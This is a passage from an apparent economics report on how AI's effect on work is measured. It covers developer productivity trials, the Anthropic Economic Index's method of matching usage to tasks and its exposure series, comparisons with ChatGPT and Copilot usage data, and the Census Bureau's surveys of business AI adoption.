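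METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers from the original trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made the time spent on a task hard to record. Both trials used tools from before March 2026 and are now out of date as estimates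 of what AI can do. Finding people who will work without AI has presumably become harder since then.

A large speed-up can also be worth less than it seems, because people start doing tasks that were not worth the time before. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. A researcher might now build an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs and that would once have taken too long. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call such work "Cadillac tasks" in *Formal Uplift*. Both survey figures are self-reports, which the 2025 trial gives good reason to distrust.

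*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also measured later stages of the workflow. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each adopter of AI tools with a similarly active developer a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every type of tool, including autonomous agents, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. They submitted 2.5 times as many *pull requests* (proposed changes that someone else reviews), but published only 1.3 times as many new versions of their software. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not.

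Demirer, Musolff and Yang use this pattern to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti chose for the whole economy. The study wasn't randomised, and it mostly leaves out software that firms build for their own use. Some of the missing output may only be delayed, since users need time to find new apps, but the gap between 17.3 and 1.3 is far too large for a few slow launches to explain.

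*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that randomised field trials disagree on whether AI raises even the number of pull requests that developers complete. Records from one mid-sized software firm suggest that AI can, given time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

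Developers submitted about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew as they kept using it. The firm approached its target only in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Reviewing became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated reviewers soon reviewed more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers didn't revert changes more often than before, so there was no sign of falling quality by this measure.

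In the chaining model's terms, the firm was lengthening its chains by letting software do more of the checking. He and colleagues also found that pull requests had become larger, so engineers weren't meeting the target just by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. A count of pull requests can't show whether customers got twice as much useful software.

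### Why reorganising took decades before

Firms invested heavily in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, but according to He and colleagues, those investments raised productivity only when firms also reorganised their workflows, taught employees new skills and let more of them make decisions. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked on how little of the computer boom showed up in productivity statistics.

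Many factories first adopted electricity by replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The bigger gains came once each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Economists call this pattern a *productivity J-curve*, in which a new technology raises productivity little at first and much more after firms reorganise around it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues get the same pattern for a single workflow, where better AI brings diminishing gains until it can handle a longer chain of steps.

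There are good reasons to expect AI to change workflows faster than earlier technologies changed factories. Rearranging a factory could require a new building, but rearranging office work may take only new software and a manager's permission. AI can also make handovers easier by summarising what has happened so far, and it can do some of the checking. The models keep improving while firms reorganise, so a chain of automated tasks that fails too often this year may work after the next release without any redesign.

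The software firm needed ten months rather than decades, but He and colleagues describe it as an unusually favourable case, with no limits on how much AI its engineers could use. Its gains were concentrated in newer code and barely present in old code, so an insurer that runs on decades-old systems may see gains closer to those in the old code. Firms also have to retrain people and agree on who is responsible when AI makes a mistake. For office work, a lag of a few years seems more plausible than a few decades, though a single company is weak evidence for that.

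### When task counts and savings move separately

The example of the five-task insurance claim assumed that AI made no mistakes. Suppose instead that AI can attempt every task and gets each one right with the same probability. The adjuster spends the same ten minutes handing over and checking each attempt at a chain of tasks, and the insurer picks the arrangement that takes the least time.

| AI gets each task right | Tasks AI does | Adjuster's expected minutes |
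|---|---|---|
| 64% | 0 of 5 | 60 |
| 66% | 5 of 5 | 57.7 |
| 80% | 5 of 5 | 30.5 |
| 90% | 5 of 5 | 16.9 |
| 99% | 5 of 5 | 10.5 |

A two-point improvement in reliability takes the insurer from using AI on none of the five tasks to using it on all of them, but saves the adjuster barely two minutes. The adjuster's time then falls by another four fifths with no change in the number of tasks using AI. Someone tracking only the share of tasks that use AI would therefore see a sharp rise before nearly all of the time savings arrived, and no change while they did.

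When AI could do only some of the tasks, the share of tasks automated rose steadily, but the savings came in jumps. If the law required a person to calculate the payment, the insurer would remain at 32 minutes per claim with 80% of its tasks automated, however good AI became. A rising share of automated tasks can therefore lead to a large gain in output or to no further gain.

The adjuster's total time per finished claim, including review time, would show the gain in either case but give little advance warning of it. To see it coming, the insurer would need to know how many separate checks remain and why a person is still needed between them. If there are three AI tasks and three separate checks, automating two more tasks could let each adjuster settle more than five times as many claims, provided that AI's ability is the only obstacle.

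Across thousands of workflows, individual jumps should average out into a smoother rise, unless a new model makes longer chains worthwhile in many firms at once. A simultaneous jump like that matters more for takeoff and is harder to foresee from national figures. Demirer, Horton and colleagues show that, under some strong assumptions, workflows like these add up to an economy with an elasticity of substitution below one, but that one can't tell from economy-wide data how the tasks inside them are arranged. Gyomai and Guidetti want a leading indicator to have a consistent lead, but the lead from task migration to output will vary with how tasks are arranged. Measuring that arrangement requires data from inside firms on the order of tasks and the checks between them.

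## Matching AI usage records to occupational task lists

Few firms publish data like that, but AI companies keep records of what people ask their models to do, and those records span many firms. Since early 2025 Anthropic has analysed its records in a series of reports called the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches requests made to its Claude models with the task lists in O\*NET. The records show which tasks people bring to AI and how much of each task they hand over, but not how an insurer arranges its workflow.

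### From a conversation to an occupation

Suppose an adjuster pastes a claim form and a policy into Claude and asks whether the policy covers the damage. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that would process this conversation in five steps.

1. Anthropic draws a random sample. For that report it took a million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat product, and a million records from its application programming interface (API), through which developers build Claude into their own software. Both samples came from one week in November 2025.
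2. Claude reads the text in place of a human analyst and answers set questions about it. Anthropic's researchers see only totals, and the system drops any group with fewer than 15 conversations or five user accounts.
3. Claude picks the O\*NET task that fits best. O\*NET has nearly 20,000 task descriptions, too many to compare at once, so in the original version of the method, by Handa and colleagues (2025), the model starts from broad groups of tasks and narrows its choice.
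4. Claude labels how the person and the model worked together. The label is automation if the user gives an instruction and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth (a *directive* conversation), or if the user only supplies feedback as Claude goes along. It is augmentation if the user develops the work jointly with Claude, asks for an explanation or wants comments on their own draft. Some conversations fit neither.
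5. Anthropic adds up the results by task and then by occupation.

The adjuster's question would count as one automated case of examining claim forms. But the label describes how the conversation was structured, and the record ends when the adjuster closes the window, so it can't show how thoroughly the adjuster then checks the answer.

If a policyholder asks Claude the same question at home, the conversation could get the same task label, because O\*NET doesn't list things people do for themselves. The January 2026 report therefore also sorted conversations by purpose. Only 46% of the chats were for work, compared with 74% of the API records.

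Because Claude does the labelling, its errors directly affect the results. For newer labels, such as whether Claude succeeded at the task, a researcher checked Claude's answers against a small set of chats that Anthropic had permission to read because users had sent feedback on them. Appel and colleagues are confident that the measures point in the right direction, but warn against treating them as exact.

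### How much of an occupation AI covers

To get from single tasks to an occupation, Anthropic takes an average weighted by time:

Coverage = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Each *w* is the share of working time spent on a task, and each *c* is a score between 0 and 1 for what AI does on that task. The meaning of the result depends on how one sets *c*.

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) uses the formula to measure *observed exposure*. It sets *c* to 0 unless a language model could in theory speed up the task and the records contain enough work-related use of Claude for that task. If both conditions hold, *c* is 1 for automated use and 0.5 for augmentation. Appel and colleagues instead set *c* to Claude's success rate on the task and call the result *effective AI coverage*.

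The numbers below are invented, for an adjuster with only five tasks.

| Task | Share of time | Use in Claude's records | *c* for observed exposure | *c* for effective coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine claim forms | 20% | Automated | 1 | 0.7 |
| Review medical and police records | 30% | Augmentation | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Enter payments | 10% | Automated | 1 | 0.9 |
| Interview claimants | 25% | None | 0 | 0 |
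| Attend mediations | 15% | None | 0 | 0 |
| **Whole occupation** | 100% | 3 of 5 tasks | **45%** | **41%** |

A plain count would give 60%, because three of the five tasks appear in the usage records. If adjusters stopped reviewing medical records with Claude and handed the whole review to it, observed exposure would rise from 45% to 60%, while the plain count and effective coverage would not change. Observed exposure is therefore the closest of the three measures to task migration.

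Weighting by time also changes which occupations look most affected. Only two of data entry workers' nine tasks appear in Claude's records, but one of them, reading source documents and entering the data, takes up most of their time, and Claude usually does it well. Their effective coverage is therefore among the highest of any occupation. Claude covers half of microbiologists' tasks but not the laboratory work that takes up most of their day, so their effective coverage is lower than the task count suggests.

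None of these measures is the *f* in the growth formula, although *f* is also a share of working time. Observed exposure gives a task full weight once the records contain enough automated use for it, even if nearly every adjuster in the country still does the task by hand.

### Observed and theoretical exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory compare observed exposure with the ratings of *theoretical exposure* published by Eloundou and colleagues in 2023. A task scores 1 in those ratings if a language model alone could halve the time needed, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise. In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure averages 94% and observed exposure 33%.

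Observed exposure is highest for computer programmers, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers are at 67%. About 30% of US workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, have no observed exposure.

Some of the gap comes from slow adoption. Authorising drug refills is fully exposed in theory, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude do it. They suggest that legal limits, specialised software and the need for human checks can all slow adoption.

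Still, the gap is a poor estimate of how much automation is left to come. A task gets the full theoretical exposure score if AI can halve the time it takes, even if a person still does it. Observed exposure gives that kind of collaboration half weight. If programmers used Claude on every task but always worked alongside it, their observed exposure would be only 50%.

The theoretical ratings also date from early 2023. They assume a model that can read at most 2,000 words and knows no recent facts. They already put computing occupations within six points of the maximum, so a capability takeoff could barely raise those scores. The ratings limit observed exposure too, because it counts only tasks with a theoretical score above zero. If Claude started doing a task that was rated impossible in 2023, observed exposure would not rise. This matters little so far, because such tasks make up only 3%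 of Claude's usage, but a fast takeoff would bring many more of them. Anthropic would need to redo the ratings regularly for the measure to be useful as a warning.

Observed exposure seems to contain some information that the theoretical ratings lack. Official US projections of an occupation's job growth from 2024 to 2034 are 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional ten points of observed exposure, and they have no such relationship with theoretical exposure. This is weak support, since Massenkoff and McCrory note that past projections added little to a simple extrapolation of earlier trends. In their own tests on employment data, they found no clear rise in unemployment and only tentative signs of slower hiring among young workers.

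### The series from 2025 to 2026

The reports give these figures for four of Anthropic's samples. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: automated | 41% | 49% | 45% | 44% |
| Chat: ten most common tasks | 21% | 23% | 24% | 19% |
| Chat: computer and mathematical tasks | 37% | 37% | 34% | 35% |
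| API: automated | – | 77% | about 75% | fell sharply |
| API: ten most common tasks | – | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| Jobs with at least a quarter of tasks seen | 36% | – | 49% | barely changed |

The automated share of chats looked like an early sign of rapid delegation in September 2025, but it later fell. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% in eight months, and that automation was more common than augmentation for the first time. By November, directive conversations had fallen to 32%. The automated share as a whole then slipped to 44% in February, according to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026).

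Part of this movement may come from changes in the model used to label the conversations. Anthropic labelled the August sample with a newer Claude model than before. When it relabelled the same conversations with the older model, the automated share was 45% instead of 49%. It changed models again for November, and the four-point fall between August and November is no bigger than the difference the earlier change made to the August sample. The rise in directive use before August is better supported, because it was still significant with the older model and appeared across many occupations.

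The mix of users also matters. February's sample coincided with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% of chats. People who had signed up at least six months earlier gave directive instructions in 29% of their conversations, compared with 38% for everyone else. Experienced users thus automated less, although Anthropic had previously suggested they might automate more. An influx of new users could therefore raise the automated share even if no firm changed how it works.

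Coding's move from chat to the API is a better candidate for an early signal. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that since August the share of computer and mathematical tasks had risen by 14% in API traffic and fallen by 18% in chat. Chat users usually paste code in and copy answers out, whereas software connected to the API can do the work where it is needed. Anthropic expects the shift to signal more imminent changes in the jobs concerned. In January it had already said that it expected tasks to move from chat to the API as they became more reliable, and that this would be a possible sign of economic effects to come (quoted in Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index*, 2026).

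However, the size of the shift is hard to judge. Much of the new API traffic comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which splits one piece of work into many small requests. Coding's share of API records can therefore grow faster than the amount of coding that AI does.

The figures for chat are also slightly inconsistent, because a decline from 37% to 35% is a fall of about 5%, not 18%. Anthropic notes that the February figure uses the 2019 version of the O\*NET occupation codes, while earlier reports used the 2010 version, which probably explains most of the difference. If so, switching codes hid most of the change over those six months.

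Sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and writing cold emails, at least doubled its share of API traffic between November and February, as did automated trading and market monitoring. Anthropic found these uses by searching for tasks that had at least doubled, so it was likely to find some. Continued growth in the same tasks in later samples would be stronger evidence.

The share of jobs with at least a quarter of their tasks seen is the least useful figure for spotting an acceleration. It is cumulative, so a task that appears in one sample is counted in all later ones, and the figure can hardly fall. It also counts an occupation once it reaches 25%, so a rise from 30% to 90% adds nothing. The figure barely changed between November and February, while Anthropic released two new versions of its strongest model. AI use may have stopped spreading to new kinds of work, but the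 figure would also have stayed flat if use was deepening in occupations already above 25%.

### Why the automated share of API traffic fell

The automated share of API traffic fell sharply in February 2026. This seems to contradict other evidence from that period, when coding was moving to agents, which do more of the work alone. The main text of Anthropic's March report mentions the fall without giving its size or a cause.

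Anthropic describes the rise in augmentation on the API as slight. If businesses had started working more collaboratively with Claude, augmentation should have risen by about as much as automation fell. The rest of automation's lost share must have gone to records that fit neither label.

A likely explanation is how Anthropic samples the API. A chat record contains a whole conversation, but an API record contains only one request and its response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, with no link to earlier requests. When a developer tells an agent to fix a bug, the agent may send dozens of requests, most containing only a file or a test result. Read on its own, such a request doesn't show a user either delegating or collaborating.

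Suppose businesses send 100 records a day and 75 of them are recognisably automated. A coding agent then adds 50 more, of which only 20 are recognisably automated. The share recognised as automated drops from 75% to 63%, although AI is doing more work with less human involvement.

An earlier Anthropic study, reposted in beSpacific's *Anthropic Economic Index*, classified 79% of Claude Code conversations as automation. Adding more whole coding sessions like these to API traffic that was 75% automated should have raised the automated share slightly rather than lowered it. The trade publication PPC Land also attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified, but presents no evidence.

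Classification is therefore the more probable cause, but this is an inference from the direction of the changes. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) for the January release lists a separate count of records with no collaboration pattern. If that count jumped in February, and jumped most for coding tasks, a change in behaviour would explain little of the shift.

Anthropic's June 2026 report avoids part of the problem by examining whole sessions. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than sessions in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the work on the same kind of task. For blog posts and articles, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained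 a single human prompt.

The comparison wasn't randomised, and people who write blog posts in a coding tool aren't typical. But it holds the task roughly constant and measures how much of it people hand over to AI, which tracks task migration much more closely than the automated share of all API records does. Anthropic also began sampling continuously for that report, instead of sampling one week every few months. Repeating this comparison monthly for a fixed set of tasks would give a reasonable early indicator.

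### Other companies' users

Anthropic's data describe Claude's users, who differ greatly from other people. OpenAI's closest equivalent is *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji and colleagues (2025), which covers about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts. A model also classified these messages, so that no researcher had to read them. Chatterji and colleagues used O\*NET too, but matched messages to broad work activities that many occupations share, such as getting information. They separated requests for information or advice from requests to produce something, rather than dividing messages into automation and augmentation.

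The results differ sharply from Anthropic's. Only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned computer programming, while computer and mathematical tasks made up 37% of Claude chats at the time. More than 70% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work. About half asked for information or advice, and 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something. OpenAI's categories differ from Anthropic's, and it counted messages rather than conversations, but neither difference could account for such a large gap in coding. If Claude lost programmers to a competitor, Anthropic's data would show a fall in automated coding even if there were none in the economy as a whole.

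Another weakness of this matching is that the result depends on whether it classifies the user's goal or the AI's action. Microsoft's study *Working with AI* (Tomlinson et al., 2025) matched each of 200,000 conversations with its assistant Copilot from 2024 to O\*NET activities twice, once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the AI did. When a user wants help printing a document, for example, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, but the AI is teaching someone to operate it. In 40% of the conversations, the two sets of activities had nothing in common.

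Anthropic's method assigns each conversation to one task. If an adjuster asks Claude how to interview a hostile witness, the conversation could count as AI use for interviewing, although Claude only coached the adjuster. Appel and colleagues raise a similar doubt about chats matched to the task of giving a lecture, since it is unclear whether the teacher then spends less time lecturing. Giving augmentation half weight reduces this error but doesn't remove it. Microsoft's double matching is better for tracking whether tasks move from workers to AI, because a task has moved only if the AI does what the worker used to do.

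The samples also cover firms poorly. Anthropic's chat sample for January 2026 came from the Free, Pro and Max plans, which individuals mostly choose for themselves. The API samples leave out companies that reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms. An insurer that bought Claude for all its staff under a company contract, or whose claims software used Claude through Amazon's cloud, could automate half its claims work without appearing in any of these samples.

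### A fixed list of tasks

Matching requests to a fixed list of tasks lets researchers compare samples, but it hides progress within each task. Modifying software to correct errors was the most common task in November 2025, accounting for 6% of chats and about a tenth of API records. Appel and colleagues point out that a debugging task could mean repairing one small error or restructuring an entire codebase. If models went from ten-minute repairs to week-long projects, the label would stay the same, and the task data would not show the kind of change in capability that someone watching for takeoff most needs to see.

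New tasks, such as checking an AI's coverage decisions, similarly get lost because Claude has to assign them to an older task or leave them unmatched. The March 2026 report found few tasks that earlier samples had not already contained. A fixed list would eventually produce this result even if people kept inventing new uses, because each sample leaves fewer entries to discover. AI research is an extreme case, and measuring it requires a much more detailed list than O\*NET provides.

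Anthropic has added measures that don't depend on O\*NET. It groups similar requests from the bottom up, which showed that cold sales emails made up about 0.5% of API traffic in November. In June it also began to classify what each conversation produces, such as a report, an app or a spreadsheet formula. These categories can pick up new work sooner, but they are less useful for identifying which occupation used to do the work.

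Whether a rare task counts as covered by AI depends on the minimum number of conversations required. Appel and colleagues estimated that Claude could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over a decade, before allowing for failures. They counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations in the sample of a million. When they lowered the minimum to 15, the estimate rose to about 5 points, although the conversations were the same. The number of covered tasks can therefore rise a great deal just because the sample is larger, so comparisons over time need to use the same sample size and the same minimum share throughout.

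### Share of usage and share of work

A more basic limitation is that the Index measures each task's share of Claude usage, while takeoff depends on how much of the task AI performs.

Suppose coverage decisions make up 1% of a million sampled records this year and 1% again next year. If Claude's total traffic has grown tenfold in the meantime, it is making ten times as many coverage decisions. The share can also rise without any additional coverage decisions, for example if people ask Claude for fewer recipes. Outsiders can't work out the totals because Anthropic's data releases contain counts from samples of constant size, and its cost figures are relative to an average of 1.

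Even with the totals, measuring how far coverage decisions had moved to AI would require dividing the number that AI made by the number that insurers made altogether, and an AI company's records contain only the first number. People who use AI heavily also report more than the records show. Anthropic launched a survey of Claude users in April 2026 and linked about 9,700 responses to usage data. The share of their work that respondents said AI could do was consistently higher than the observed exposure of their occupations. Some difference was to be expected, because respondents were asked what AI could do, not what it was doing.

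Korinek and colleagues took the share of tasks that AI affects from Claude usage records. Those records don't show the total work done on each task, so the researchers had to use surveys of firms to estimate how much of that work AI was doing.

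## Surveys that ask firms and workers which tasks AI does

Surveys can reach firms that never appear in an AI company's records, including those that use no AI. They could therefore supply the missing total, if the person answering for each firm knows what its staff are doing.

The largest survey of this kind in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau divides about 1.2 million nonfarm employers into six panels and contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business answers once every 12 weeks for a year. Every round includes a question about AI use. From 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, the survey also included a much longer set of questions, the AI supplement (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026).

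*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10% of those asked. The Bureau adjusts its figures for nonresponse, but no adjustment can fully correct for managers whose feelings about AI affect whether they reply.

### Firms, functions and workers

The supplement covered AI use at three levels. Businesses first said whether they had used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. They then selected the functions in which they had used AI in the past six months from a list of 15 that included finance, customer service and legal compliance. Finally, they reported whether their employees had used AI to help with work tasks, and for which kinds of task employees had used generative AI.

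Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function. The figure rose to 32% when weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more. Between 50% and 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used it. Among adopters, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%).

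Employees used AI for work tasks in 23% of firms, or 41% when firms are weighted by employment. Among firms whose employees used generative AI, 85% mentioned writing or editing, 50% looking things up and 47% analysing documents. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that only 13% mentioned coding, although computing tasks make up about a third of Claude chats.

A firm's employees may use AI when its business functions don't, or the reverse. An insurer whose adjusters paste policies into ChatGPT on their own initiative may truthfully report only employee use, while one with an automated phone line might report only use in a business function. Bonney and colleagues found both patterns.

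### How many firms have replaced tasks

One question comes close to measuring task migration. Firms using AI reported whether, in the past six months, it had performed a task that an employee used to do, enhanced a task that an employee still does, or introduced a new task. They could choose more than one answer, or none. Firms that reported AI performing a task an employee used to do then said whether it had taken over a small, moderate or large number of tasks.

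Bonney and colleagues report that 66% of users rely on AI solely to augment tasks, but this is presumably a share of only the firms that reported some effect on tasks. In national figures from the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, 51.5% of AI-using firms chose "none of the above" when asked about such effects. Tabarrok puts the share that enhanced an employee's task at 44%, while Bonney and colleagues put it at 91%. The two figures agree if the 91% also leaves out firms that reported no effect. If both of Bonney and colleagues' percentages have that base, about a third of all AI-using firms only augment tasks, and about half see no effect on tasks.

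Surprisingly, some firms that use AI report that it neither replaces, helps with nor adds any task. Some may have used it too little to report any effect on tasks, and others may have swapped one piece of software for another. AI had replaced existing software or equipment in 16% of AI-using firms and an employee's task in 10%.

The shares are even smaller as a percentage of all firms. The right-hand column below gives approximate figures, calculated by multiplying each share by the 18% of firms that use AI.

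| Reported effect in the past six months | Share of AI-using firms | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI enhanced an employee's task | 44% | 8% |
| AI did a task an employee used to do | 10% | 1.8% |
| AI took over a large number of tasks | 0.7% | 0.13% |
| AI increased total employment | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| AI decreased total employment | 2.0% | 0.4% |

The Bureau had asked similar questions two years earlier, in the winter of 2023–24. Tabarrok finds that, among firms where AI had replaced tasks, the share reporting a large number rose from 2.4% to 7.1%, and the share reporting a moderate number rose from 13% to 22%. The change is probably real, because the Bureau had broadened its definition of AI use in the meantime, which should have added lighter users and lowered both shares. But the 7.1% represents only around 150 responding firms, and "a large number" has no fixed meaning. A three-person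 insurance agency might call four tasks a large number, while a national insurer might mean four hundred, so the answers can't be converted into a share of work.

The share of AI-using firms reporting a decrease in employment fell from 2.6% to 2.0%, which Tabarrok finds reassuring. But many more firms were using AI by then, so the share of all firms reporting a decrease rose from about 0.13% to 0.4%. The share reporting an increase rose by a similar factor, and the broader definition explains part of both rises. Reported cuts remain rare, and slightly more firms added jobs because of AI than cut them.

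In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), firms that reported no AI use in any function were instructed to skip these questions. The supplement therefore can't capture tasks that workers hand to AI informally. If adjusters had used a chatbot for half their reading without telling their employer, the employer might never have reached the question about replaced tasks.

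### Which answers go with job cuts

Bonney and colleagues also used regressions, which showed that decreases in employment were more common among firms that used AI in more functions and among firms that had made more operational investments in it, such as staff training, new workflows and technology purchases. The number of tasks for which workers used AI had no significant link to decreases once the regression accounted for these two factors.

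If this holds up, the most common survey question, whether people use AI at work, is the least informative about jobs. It would be better to ask how many parts of the business use AI and what the business has changed to accommodate it. That fits the five-task claims example, in which automating a few scattered tasks barely changed how many adjusters the insurer needed. According to Tabarrok, 64% of firms that adopted AI had changed nothing to use it, and only 15% had built new workflows.

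The regression can't establish that broad use of AI causes job cuts. An insurer under pressure to save money might buy AI and lay people off for the same reason. Large firms have more functions in which to use AI and more jobs to cut, so size could produce the same pattern unless the regression fully accounts for it. The outcome is also the respondent's opinion of AI's effect on employment, and a manager who has spent heavily on AI may credit it with cuts that would have happened anyway. Only around 400 responding firms reported a decrease. In *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, a presentation from inside the Census Bureau, Jarmin (2026) also cautions that causal effects are difficult to establish from surveys like this one.

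Workers' use may still be useful as an early sign despite the result for it. Employees may try AI first, after which their employer adopts it across several functions and later cuts jobs. A regression that holds the number of functions fixed would exclude this indirect link between workers' use and job cuts, so workers' use would appear not to matter even though it came first.

Timing would help settle this, but all the supplement's questions about effects cover the same six months. The Bureau already asks each business, four or five times in a year, whether its number of paid employees has risen or fallen. It could use those answers to check whether firms with broad AI use in the winter of 2025–26 shrank more than similar firms over the following months, without asking anyone to guess the cause.

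### What a change of wording does

The share of firms that reported using AI rose from 10% in September 2025 to 17.3% in November, mostly because the Census Bureau changed the question. The Bureau first asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services" and later whether it used AI "in any of its business functions". An insurer that used AI only to write job advertisements could truthfully have answered no in September and yes in November.

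*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, puts the jump between the two series at 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing, so no single correction factor can join them. Factories apparently used AI in their offices long before they used it to make things.

The old wording also produced a false sign of slowdown. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart, based on the Census figures, showing AI adoption falling among large companies. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) updated the chart a year later. Under the new wording, use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in early October. Because the question changed, it is impossible to tell whether the dip was noise or a pause, but no lasting decline followed.

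On 19 October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again, after an executive order renamed AI. Businesses now report whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the term used to be artificial intelligence. This change seems to have affected the results much less. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which compiles the Census results, shows use among all US firms at 24.6% in the last survey with the old term and at 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two with the new one.

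### Why firms, workers and executives give different figures

Allen compares the Census survey with two others from late 2025. The Real-Time Population Survey asks workers whether they use generative AI in their jobs. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, asks senior executives about their firms.

| Survey | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census, firms | AI in any business function, past two weeks | 18% of firms |
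| Census, weighted by employment | The same | 32% |
| Workers | Generative AI in their own job | 41% of workers |
| Executives, weighted by employment | Any of seven AI technologies | 78% |
| Executives, weighted by employment | Text generation with language models | 54% |

Allen attributes most of the disagreement to who is counted. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but employ 27% of workers, while firms with at least 250 make up 0.9% and employ 56%. For example, if nine insurers have ten employees each and no AI, and a tenth has 110 employees, 44 of whom use AI, then 10% of the firms use AI, 55% of employees work at a firm that uses it, and 22% of employees use it themselves.

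Weighting can't be the main reason for the gap between the Census and executive figures, though. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers by employment, the figure rose from 18% to 32%, less than a quarter of the way to the executives' 78%. Without weights, the executives' figure is still 69%. The executive survey's sample contains many more large firms, but the Census figure for large firms was only about 30% early in 2026.

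Most of the gap must therefore come from the questions and the people answering them. The executives chose from a list that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning, which would remind them of uses that a general question might not. Allen suggests that Census respondents may still think only substantial use counts, and about one in ten don't know whether their firm uses AI. Senior executives may also feel pressure to say their firm uses AI.

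The workers' answers suggest that Census respondents miss some of their colleagues' AI use. If 41% of workers use generative AI, more than 41% should work at firms where somebody uses it, unless everyone at those firms does. Yet the employment-weighted Census figure for firms whose employees use AI of any kind is also 41%. Allen doubts that unapproved use by staff still explains much of the disagreement between surveys, because executives report such high adoption. That is reasonable for executives, but it doesn't show that the people who fill in the Census form are equally well informed.

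The differences persisted through 2026. In the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026), two thirds of 313 Texas executives said in May that their firms used AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from May and June in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use at their organisations, though 36% of them worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The latest Census figure, for the two weeks to 1 November, was 25%. A rise in reported use therefore means very little unless it comes from repeating the same survey with the same wording.

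Even within one survey, a yes-or-no question eventually stops capturing growth in AI use. The Texas figure was the same in May 2026 as in December 2025, although firms that already used AI may have been using it far more. Frequency of use is a better measure. In November 2025, 12% of American workers used generative AI daily at work, up from about 9% a year earlier. Hours of use would be better still, because they could be compared with total working time. Among the executives Allen describes, the most common answer was up to one hour a week.

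### Employment in four countries

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, and use averaged 1.5 hours a week, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

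The same executives expected that over the next three years AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. These forecasts are much closer to Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario than to their extreme one. Employees instead expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

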